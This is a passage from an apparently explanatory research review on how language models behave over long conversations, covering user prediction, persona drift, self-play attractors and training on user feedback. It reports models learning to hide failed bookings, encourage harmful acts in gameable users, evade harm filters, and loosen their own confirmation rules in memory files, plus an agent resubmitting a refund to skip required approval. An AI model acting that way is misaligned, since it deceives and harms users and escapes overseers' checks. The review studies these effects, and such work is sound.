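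The rates also varied with the task. Without sampling, the gpt-oss models wrote follow-ups for 17–21% of the expert science questions in GPQA Diamond, but for almost none of the maths problems.

Two controls changed the assistant's turn to test whether the user's turn would change too. In the first, Shekkizhar and colleagues cut the last quarter of the reply, with a minimum of 25 tokens. On the maths problems, GLM's follow-up rate rose from 1.0% to 55.0% and gpt-oss-120b's from zero to 24.2%, while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at zero. The follow-ups were often requests to finish the answer.

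The second control added a closing question, such as "What do you think?", to the reply. For most of the models, this did little to make the user they wrote respond. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate rose from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM's rose only from 4.7% to 5.0%, even though it changed 99% of its user turns. Qwen3.5-27B changed only 6.3% of its user turns, and its follow-up rate fell from 1.0% to zero.

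Shekkizhar and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-2B with the CollabLLM method, which scores a reply by the simulated conversation that follows it. They trained one version to imitate the assistant's side of about 5,000 multi-turn examples and another with reinforcement learning. They trained neither version to write user turns. With imitation, the follow-up rate on IFBench rose from 1.0% to 48.0%, but maths accuracy fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. With reinforcement learning, the follow-up rate rose to 10.0% and maths accuracy rose to 67.4%.

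### Does failing to write the turn mean failing to foresee it?

Models probably don't build a picture of the user or foresee the next reply, at least not in general. Post-training usually skips the user's messages, so nothing maintains a model's skill at writing them. If many training conversations consist of a single exchange, the text after a user marker is nearly always a new request. However, as Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge, a network could hold a good forecast of the reply in its activations and still write something useless as the user's next message.

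Temperature 0 can also hide a model's forecast of the user's reply. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance to repeating the question word for word and spreads the other 90% over thousands of differently worded reactions. The repetition could then be the most likely single reply, even though a reaction of some kind is much more likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because no Qwen model exceeded 22% on the maths problems even at temperature 1.

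The setting also affects how often a model writes follow-ups. The untrained Qwen3.5-2B wrote almost none on the benchmarks but wrote them in 36.7% of a set of health conversations. The markers alone can't explain the failures, since the Qwen models share a template and their follow-up rates on GPQA Diamond at temperature 0 ranged from zero to 13.1%.

Other work suggests that how well a model predicts users depends on its training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained as assistants imitate users poorly, and that better assistants imitate them worse. Models trained to write the user's side came closer to human behaviour. *OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model to predict the user's next query, rewarding it when its guess matched the intent of the real one. With the whole conversation as input, this training raised the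 model's average score from 35.1 to 42.4, compared with 45.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such training. The study excluded conversations whose next query nobody could reasonably have predicted, so these scores overstate how predictable users are.

There is little direct evidence from inside a network. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) examines a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. It uses the logit lens, which translates activations from intermediate layers into the words they would produce. When the user had just said "their", one of the decoded words was "pro", and the user's next word was "pros". A test of the model's output alone would miss this forecast, but the evidence comes from a handful of examples and looks only one word ahead within a sentence. It doesn't show that the model foresees a reaction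 to something it is about to say.

### Predicting real people

Even when asked directly, leading models predict users' next messages rather badly. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then predicted the users' next messages, and other models scored each prediction's similarity to the real message from 0 to 100. The average score was 21.6 with the conversation alone and 30.6 with the users' private notes added.

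The notes were hard to infer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, even though the model could usually see the user's next message when guessing a reaction. One cause is that people don't always say what they think. The notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, but the messages contained only 450. A model that predicted every message perfectly would still miss much of the displeasure its replies caused, and training that relied on those messages for feedback would miss it too.

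*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained on a judge's verdicts received steadily higher scores while assigning lower probability to what people actually said. Some of the improvement in experiments like *OnePred* could also be higher scores without better prediction of real replies, although human raters there gave scores close to the judges'.

A more basic limitation is that none of these scores measures whether a model can predict how different replies would change the user's reaction. Someone planning a holiday may ask about hotels after asking about flights, whatever the assistant says, and a model can predict that from the topic alone. The truncation and question controls come closest to testing this ability, because they change the reply and keep the user's request fixed. But they only test whether the model's imagined user reacts differently. Checking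 whether real users react as predicted would also require randomly assigning them different replies.

### What would count as representing a future reply?

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims about a model that is about to act: that its activations contain information about a possible future, that it computes that future, and that the information influences what it does. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next.

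Sion's own experiments show how hard the first claim is to test. Gemma-4-31B read descriptions of small mazes and chose action A or B. The probe's task was to identify a state two steps along the path the model did not choose. In an early design, the target always coincided with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without tracing any path. With a better target, the probe was right about both mazes in a matched pair only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice.

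Later analysis found another shortcut. A decoder that could identify the chosen path's state could find the other by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of mazes in which the choice and the candidate states stayed the same but the correct answer switched. A decoder given only the choice and the candidates must give the same answer both times, so it can't average above 50%. The probe reached 52.1%, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such representations, since a different probe might find them.

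The same shortcuts could explain apparent evidence that a model foresees a user's reaction. A probe that predicts annoyance before the assistant replies may only be detecting that the user is already annoyed. Better evidence would come from pairs of conversations in which the assistant sends the same reply but the user would have reacted differently to an alternative. Researchers would then have to change the model's representation of the expected reaction and see whether the model picks another reply. The steering experiments did this for attributes such as income and intent, but not for expected reactions.

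### When training makes a partner worth modelling

A network is more likely to encode facts about its partner if it can act on them. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to play a cooperative cooking game. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. Each network could decide which job its partner did, and was rewarded only for the team's output.

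Probes could read the partners' speeds from the agent's memory, even for partners it had never met, and they grew more accurate as a game went on. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and output recovered. Agents that trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs encoded much less about their partners, less even than agents that had trained with only one. Part of this gap may arise simply because an agent that assigns jobs also controls which of its partner's skills it observes.

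Unlike these agents, language models are rewarded directly in pre-training for predicting the other party, so they can develop a model of the user without having any influence over the user. Multi-turn reinforcement learning adds that influence, and the cooking result makes it plausible that a language model would then encode more about the user. The rise in Qwen3.5-2B's follow-ups after reinforcement learning fits this, but they rose far more when the model was trained to imitate fixed transcripts, which gave it no influence over anyone.

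## How does a model's role change as a conversation grows longer?

A chatbot's persona depends partly on its context, and every message adds to that context. Persona drift is a gradual change in the persona without a change of instructions. Researchers have looked for it in models' activations, answers to personal questions, opinions and writing style. They have found plenty of change, but some of it is sudden and some has little to do with the persona.

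### The Assistant Axis

To follow a persona from one reply to the next, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates the default Assistant from other characters. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and computed the direction as follows:

1. They had the model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. With five prompts per role and 240 questions, it wrote 1,200 answers in each role.
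2. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role.
3. They computed another vector from the model's answers in its ordinary Assistant character.
4. They subtracted the average role vector from the Assistant vector.

The result, v, is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on this axis is the projection h·v, where h is the average activation over the reply. More Assistant-like replies have higher positions.

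Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so the axis needs independent support. Lu and colleagues found a similar direction when they left out the Assistant and looked for the one along which the roles differed most. It had fantastical characters at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end also made the models more likely to speak as someone else, for example by claiming a birthplace, and stronger pushes often produced mystical prose.

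Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. When the user wanted help with code or writing, the tested models drifted only slightly and stayed in the Assistant's usual range. They moved much further away when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is self-aware. This happened with all three tested models, whichever model played the user. In one case study, a user said they would never talk to anyone but Qwen, and Qwen promised to be with them forever.

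Distance from the Assistant isn't harmful in itself. Qwen was about equally far from the Assistant when it played an angel as when it played a demon, but it answered harmful questions more often as the demon. Across all the roles, the correlation between position and harmful answers was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

Requests for bounded tasks and technical explanations kept models near the Assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away. In a regression, the meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, and less on where the model was before.

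The regression supports this only weakly, because it pooled all four topics. Therapy messages resemble one another and coincide with low positions, so a predictor given only the topic would predict position well but turn-to-turn changes badly. A case study is stronger evidence. After a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round safety training) got Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

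To keep a model from drifting, the researchers used activation capping, which changes the activations at a given layer to

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed. If h·v is above τ, the minimum is zero and h stays the same. If h·v is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. With τ set near the Assistant's average position, capping some of the later layers cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four benchmarks. When the researchers sent Qwen the isolated user's messages again with capping on, it still offered support but encouraged the user to connect with other people. Position along the axis therefore affects what these three models write, although none was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

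### A sudden change in coding sessions

Coding may keep a model close to the Assistant during the work but still change how it answers other questions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, most of them software work, from people using Claude Code or Codex, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands. They copied the context at various points, added a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" to the copy, and then discarded it so the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked each question after meaningless filler of the same length and structure. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual cautious assistant. In one example, the model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the coding session.

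On a session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the filler. Among the models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed most, by 1.20 points, and GPT-6 hardly changed.

Across the 57 sessions, the change in the model's role was already present a tenth of the way through and shrank slightly afterwards, so "drift" is an odd word for it. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be text of this general kind rather than a long shared history. Compaction, in which the software summarises older context to save space, did not reliably undo the change.

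The measured size of the change also depends on the judge. The main judge scored Claude Sonnet 5 an average of 0.165 points lower after real sessions, but scores from judges in five model families differed even on the direction of the change. They were consistent about which models were more susceptible. A reminder of about 78 tokens brought the scores back up, but it stated that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which largely determines the answers to several of the test questions.

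### Opinions, agreement and style

As its context grows, a model can change what it says it believes and will do. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions before and after an activity that added text to their context. For moral dilemmas and safety questions, each model spent ten rounds in discussion with a model from another family, and each tried to convince the other. For political questions, the models read up to 80,000 words on a topic or researched it online. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs and of behaviours that changed.

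| Model | Stated, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs when its partner tried to persuade it with information. It changed only 1.7% of its political answers after online research, so its answers are not generally unstable. But the debates concerned questions on which models often disagree, where a little persuasion may reverse an answer.

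The models' behaviour only loosely followed their stated beliefs. Claude changed its actions more often than its opinions, and GPT-5 did the reverse. In one-sided persuasion, stated beliefs mostly changed in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing in later ones. Changing one's mind after hearing an argument can be reasonable, but it matters more for an assistant's role when the model is deciding whether to comply with a request it had refused.

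Context can also make a model more agreeable when nobody is arguing with it. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversation from 38 people and tested models with and without it. Condensed user profiles, like those chatbots keep in memory, raised agreement most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, the users' context made four of the five models more agreeable. Synthetic conversations with no information about the user also made some models more agreeable, so a model may become more agreeable without learning anything about the user.

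Mirroring of a user's political views increased only when the model could infer those views correctly, which users said it did about half the time.

Models also pick up the style of the text they are continuing. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) had 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's lines in existing dialogues. It measured how much each reply differed in length from the preceding message, relative to their combined length. The models matched length significantly more closely than the original human speakers in 62.5% of comparisons, and reused more of the other speaker's words in 79.2%.

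Models seem to acquire most of their style matching when they learn to continue text. On most measures, instruction-tuned models copied users' style less than their base versions did, and larger models tended to copy slightly less than smaller ones. The exception was proper nouns, which the instruction-tuned models repeated more. If assistants had learned to copy style to please users, we would expect post-training to increase the copying.

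### Two models talking to each other

In self-play, a conversation between two copies of the same model, no human is there to change the subject. Anthropic ran 200 such conversations of 30 turns for its Claude Opus 4 system card, a report on the model's behaviour and safety, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. The copies moved from philosophy to effusive gratitude, and by turn 30 most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, empty space or emoji, including 2,725 spiral emoji in one transcript.

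Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not train the model to behave this way. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests in which Claude had a specific task or role. When the copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual stage.

Other Claude models' conversations develop differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and the conversation itself as the most common topic for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). For Claude Mythos Preview, the most common topic was uncertainty, and according to *Section 7* of the notes, 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops of commentary instead of bliss or emoji.

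*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) compared self-play with conversations between different models. Each pair debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The researchers turned every message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. They compared the models' final messages.

Their separation score for model A is the average squared distance from A's endpoints to those of the nearest other model, B, divided by the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own end state, and every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But if W_A and W_B are the two models' spreads and d is the distance between their centres, the score equals

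S = (W_A + W_B + d²) / W_A = 1 + (W_B + d²) / W_A

This score can't be less than 1, and two models with identical distributions of endpoints would score 2, so the scores alone don't establish that the models have distinct end states. The way the conversations developed is better evidence. They began in the same region and separated by model, even when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposite sides to defend. When the researchers repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, the repeats ended in similar places.

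To measure pull, let s_A and s_B be the endpoints of A and B in self-play on a topic, and m the endpoint of A when it talks to B. The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

The score is 0 if model A has made no progress towards model B's self-play endpoint and 1 if it has gone the whole way in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.266. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665, though it appears in only one of the 17 pairs in the paper's results.

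Chance can also produce a positive α. If m, s_A and s_B were three random draws from the same distribution, m would be as likely to fall nearer to s_B as to s_A, and α would average 0.5. The raw values therefore need to be compared with a baseline from repeated self-play. The evidence that partners affect each other is stronger. Partners' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than their self-play endpoints, and random draws would show no such difference on average. Models paired with Claude Haiku also commented more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does in self-play. Influence did not always lead to agreement, and Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance throughout its debates.

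### User pressure, fading instructions or the model's own words?

User pressure clearly contributes to the changes in the debates and probably to those in the therapy conversations. But it can't be the only cause, since ordinary coding sessions changed how models answered personal questions even though no one pressed them to change.

Another explanation is that a model attends less to its opening instructions as more text follows them. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations with a simulated friend, each 28 turns long. Repeating the full description of the student at intervals reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Drift fell by 87%, the largest reduction, when a second model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and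 wrote a specific correction.

These results suggest that fading instructions cause some of the drift, but they don't show how much. On the fixed schedule, the repeated description was present for only three of the student's 14 replies, so repeating it might not have stopped the drift even if fading were the only cause. The success of specific corrections is little evidence about the cause, since corrections can counteract drift whatever causes it. Fading instructions also can't explain the drift away from the Assistant in the therapy conversations, because Lu and colleagues gave those models no system prompt that could fade.

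The third candidate is the model's own earlier text. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested its effect by removing it. They had four models answer messages from real chats, with different versions of the earlier conversation in the context:

- With a one-sentence summary in place of each earlier reply, answers were often as good as with the full conversation or better, and their median length was about 25% shorter.
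- With only a placeholder in place of each reply, quality fell modestly, but answers stayed on topic about as well.
- With the user's earlier messages removed too, answers became much worse.

Earlier replies also led to mistakes in later ones. In one chat, a user asked for code to visualise data with one method and later asked to switch to another. With its earlier answer in the context, the model carried over a setting that was wrong for the new method, but it wrote correct code when that answer was left out.

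This shows that assistant text in the context can preserve errors and habits of style, but the experiment measured answer quality, not persona. In the main comparison, the earlier replies also came from the logged chats rather than the models under test, and the 23 models in Ding and colleagues' comparison all read a session that Claude had written. So a model's character can change after it reads assistant text that it didn't write.

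The same method could help explain persona drift. Researchers could replay the therapy conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing the model's replies with neutral summaries. If the model still drifted from the Assistant persona, the user's messages would be enough to cause the drift. If it didn't, the drift would depend on the model's own earlier replies.

### Does drift level off?

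Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. At each turn t, they measured the divergence D_t between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 reading the same conversation. Some of the models were rewriting text under conflicting instructions, and others were playing customers. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing, and reminders of the goal lowered it. The researchers fitted the equation

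D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t

and estimated the stable level as −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

They interpret a negative b as a force that restores the model after it has strayed, but b would also be near −1 without such a force if divergence varied randomly around a constant average. Much of the 20.4 may be a constant difference between a small Llama model and GPT-4.1. The runs were also short, and the rewriting task lasted only eight turns. Still, levelling off fits the coding sessions, where the change came early and then shrank slightly. That doesn't mean the level is harmless, since Claude's spiritual exchanges also settled into a pattern.

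### Can an end state arise without a goal?

A simple model shows how repeated conditioning could lead to an extreme end state. Suppose each copy's message has a warmth x, and each copy keeps 90% of the warmth of the message it has just read and adds 0.1 of its own:

x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.1

Suppose the warmth of a model's reply is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the warmth of the message it answers. With a partner who always writes neutrally, the model's warmth stays at 0.1, but when it talks to a copy of itself, the warmth approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, ten times as much. Starting from zero, it gets 52% of the way there in seven messages and 96% in thirty. Neither copy prefers a warmth of 1, and nothing in the process selects for it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* makes this argument informally, comparing such a conversation to asking an AI to copy its own picture repeatedly, so that tiny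 biases accumulate.

Claude Opus 4's behaviour fits this account. It arrived at the same state from unrelated tasks, but that needn't mean it was steering towards that state, since the end state in the toy model doesn't depend on where the conversation starts either. When the copies were able to end their conversations, they did so before reaching bliss, which would be strange if they had been aiming for it, though having that option may have changed what they were trying to do.

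A model can also pull its partner without trying to steer it. In the toy model, a copy that picked up none of its partner's warmth would never change, and its partner would do all the adjusting. By Ko and Geiping's measure, that copy would dominate the conversation just because its partner had no effect on it. A model trying to change its partner would have to track how its partner responded and adapt when its approach failed.

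None of these experiments applies the counterfactual test for learned influence, because none changes the effects of a model's messages while keeping everything else the same. In self-play, one could replace the second copy with a simulated partner that responds plainly to gratitude and gratefully to plain messages. A model that only continues the tone of what it reads would match its partner's tone, whereas one that writes to elicit warm replies would learn to write plainly and keep doing so even as its partner's messages grew warmer. Until someone runs such a test, conditioning is the simpler explanation for the end states and for most of the style matching and drift. Training may still have produced the small biases that accumulate, perhaps because people preferred slightly warmer replies, but that alone wouldn't make the end state a goal.

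### Changes that outlast the conversation

The case that models learn to influence their own role is stronger when a model can write to its own memory. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps files of notes and instructions and rereads them in later sessions. They tested it with four models in simulated everyday chats of 24 turns, with no attacker. The agent sometimes turned a passing request or a local preference into a permanent rule. For example, permission to skip a confirmation once could become a habit of not asking.

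The researchers scored the edits for weaker confirmation rules, wider use of tools and fewer checks on risky actions. Average scores for routine chats ranged from 3.90 to 6.66, depending on the model. Chats that included a malicious instruction scored about the same, from 3.66 to 7.06. The scores measure what the agent wrote in its files, not whether it later did anything harmful.

A note in a memory file is useful only because it affects later inputs. An agent that has learned to write such notes, and would stop if nothing ever read them again, shows learned influence, which is what the memory feature is for. The looser permissions are more likely a side effect of careless summarising. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests testing this by guaranteeing the agent the same permissions in future sessions, whatever it writes. An agent that had edited its files to gain those permissions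 would no longer have a reason to do so, but a careless one would write the same note as before.

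## Do models learn to steer users when user reactions are the reward?

Most of the persona drift described so far could arise without any reward for it. Training a model on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down adds a reward, which the model can earn by helping people or by getting them to press thumbs up some other way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what models learn from such training. They used simulated users because repeatedly deploying the models to real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

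### Thumbs up from simulated users

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from single replies labelled good or bad, so it suits the feedback that companies get from users. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model talked to simulated users, starting from situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
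2. Another model, judging as the user would, rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings counted as thumbs up, and the sixteenth with the lowest as thumbs down.
4. KTO made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

The label applied to the whole conversation, so a good rating for the second reply could also reinforce the first reply. The table shows average ratings before and after training in each of the four settings. In the therapy setting, all the users reward encouragement of their worst impulses.

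| Setting | Replies per conversation | Rating before | Rating after | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking assistance | 2 | 2.9 | 8.3 | To hide failed bookings |
| Action advice | 2 | 8.4 | 9.5 | To play down the risks of a harmful choice |
| Political questions | 1 | 6.8 | 9.6 | To agree with extreme views |

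Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. Training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

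In the booking conversations, the reservation tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to suggest that the user might not want the booking. The chance to hide the failure was easy to spot, because the model had been told in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it informed them.

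Not all of these results are examples of steering. A therapy user who wants permission to overspend already wants it before the model writes anything. The model learned to please that user at the user's expense, but the conversation ends after one reply, so there is no later message for the model to influence. The user's rating affects the model's weights but never appears in its input.

### Changing what the user does

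In the action-advice setting, the model comes closest to learning to influence its later inputs. The user is undecided about doing something risky, such as skipping the medication that protects a transplanted organ. After the model's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation draws the user's decision from that estimate. The user then reports back, and the model replies again. Users who take the risk always have a good experience, which tends to raise their later ratings.

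A made-up example shows how this rewards steering. Suppose users rate the first reply 8 on average, whether it is balanced or encouraging. 30% of them take the risk after a balanced reply, and 70% do after an encouraging one. Those who take it rate the second reply 9, and the others rate it 7. The conversation then averages 7.8 after a balanced reply and 8.2 after an encouraging one. This advantage comes entirely from changing what users do, and the encouraging reply would still lead to a higher average as long as users rated it less than 0.8 points below the balanced one.

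The trained model greatly increased the share of users who took the risk, partly by not mentioning the possible harm. If it learned this because of the users' decisions, it passes the retraining version of the counterfactual test, because replying this way would have no advantage if the model were retrained with users whose decisions no reply could change.

But the model may also have learned to give an encouraging first reply for the immediate rating. The rating model's prompt described the user as emotional and as hating replies that refuse to engage, so encouragement could have scored better right away. The overall ratings can't show how much each incentive contributed, but retraining the model with users whose decisions are random could help separate them.

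### Learning whom to target

Many people seeking therapy would rather hear a hard truth than have a chatbot approve of their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed users who reward harmful encouragement, whom they call gameable, with users who punish it. Notes in the model's context described the gameable users as dependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as independent. The average ratings show what happened when only 2% of users were gameable:

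| Therapy users in training | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| All gameable | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2% gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Training with only gameable users produced a model that other users hated. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat the two groups differently. It advised one version of a restaurant owner to explore the causes of his anger, but told another version, identical except that he was suggestible, to yell at his staff more often.

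The online summary *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs* reports that harm to gameable users hardly depended on their share of the population. It suggests that the number of examples matters more than the proportion, just as a language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training text. A company with millions of users could therefore have plenty of examples from a very small minority.

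Targeting rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that KTO had just eroded the model's safety training. It also comes close to the counterfactual test within a single training run, because users who react in opposite ways to encouragement ended up being treated in opposite ways. A follow-up addressed the possibility that the word "dependent" already suggests how to treat someone. Half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in whether users liked red or blue. The model still learned to target people who liked red, and it learned this faster than with the original notes. Liking red is no reason to encourage someone to smoke, so the difference in treatment must have come from the ratings.

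Another follow-up gave gameable users and other users identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only from their reply to its first message. It often misjudged them, but 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. This setup creates a more specific incentive to influence the user's reply, because a first message that gets users to reveal their type makes the second easier to tailor. The harm rates don't show whether the model learned to write such messages or only used what users happened to disclose.

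After deployment, though, a model that writes only one reply could not detect that people who like red had come to hate encouragement, so it would keep encouraging them.

### The reasons it gave

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy model to reason privately before replying, which it had never done in training. They prompted it to state its goals and to keep asking why it had them, because milder prompts had produced vague answers.

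The model usually justified harmful advice as being good for the user, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. In an extreme test, its notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, but it advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In another case, it wrote that it needed to validate a user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy".

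Training can't have rewarded the motive in this trace, because each therapy conversation lasted one reply and the reward didn't depend on whether the user returned. The model may have drawn the motive from human writing about manipulative therapists, or produced it because it was prompted to give a deeper motive. So although the trace sounds like an admission of learned influence, it is poor evidence of why the model gave the advice. The advice itself did depend on how users had reacted in training.

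### Why filters didn't solve it

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it did make the model look safer. On a test of whether models give in to users' mistaken answers, a therapy model trained with safety data scored 0.06, compared with 0.14 before training (lower is better), although it remained harmful to gameable users. When 2% of users were gameable and the training included no safety data, the score was 0.13, so the test also failed to detect that the model was targeting those users.

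Filtering worked somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful from those selected for training. Versions of the filter used a general instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale, and one version turned the rejected replies into negative examples, but none clearly outperformed the others.

Filtering seems to have fallen short for two reasons. In the booking and action-advice settings, the filter missed subtle nudges, even though its instructions for booking listed hiding an error as an example of deception. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. The online summary suggests that the model learned from small differences among the remaining conversations. If users consistently prefer the slightly more indulgent of two acceptable replies, a model might extrapolate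 to a reply that any filter would have removed.

With the filter in place, the booking model largely stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying anything. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because manipulation is still rewarded and removing one form of it leads to another.

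Under the filter, training replaced the lying with another way to avoid a complaint about the failed booking. This is also evidence that the model had learned behaviour that depended on how users react, because a simple habit of lying would have faded without a replacement.

A model can evidently carry influence it learned in one setting into another where that influence was never rewarded. The model trained on action advice also lied consistently about bookings, and booking users rated it 7.7 on average, compared with 2.9 for the original model. It had never practised bookings, so booking users' reactions can't have taught it to lie about them. A model's behaviour with one group of users may therefore be weak evidence of what those users reward.

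### Two replies are not a long conversation

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a tool that always breaks and risks that always turn out well. They argue that models could learn harmful strategies even if only a small minority of real users rewarded them. This seems plausible, because people like hearing that they are right and can give a thumbs up long before most bad consequences appear. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That makes it less likely that the effect is limited to simulated users, though the evaluators were not users talking about their own lives.

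The length of the conversations is a bigger limitation for the question of roles. No main experiment had more than two replies. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly beyond the level seen with one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may well be right, but the experiment gives no evidence that a model learned to set up manipulation over many turns, for instance by first becoming a user's confidant and later using that position.

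The notes about users were partly meant to stand in for what a model could learn in a very long conversation. Training with them showed that a model can learn to exploit such knowledge. But the model was given the notes, so it didn't have to acquire that knowledge through its own messages.

### Adapting without training

A model can also adapt to feedback while its weights stay fixed, because it can read the feedback in its context. In 2024, Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking when it causes harmful side effects, and they distinguished two forms.

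In output refinement, the model repeatedly revises its output. For example, an assistant that writes a shop's daily post and sees how many comments each post gets might make each one slightly more provocative than the last, until most of the comments are arguments. In policy refinement, the model changes its approach to the task. If a refund fails because it needs a manager's approval, an assistant might resubmit it under a category that needs no approval.

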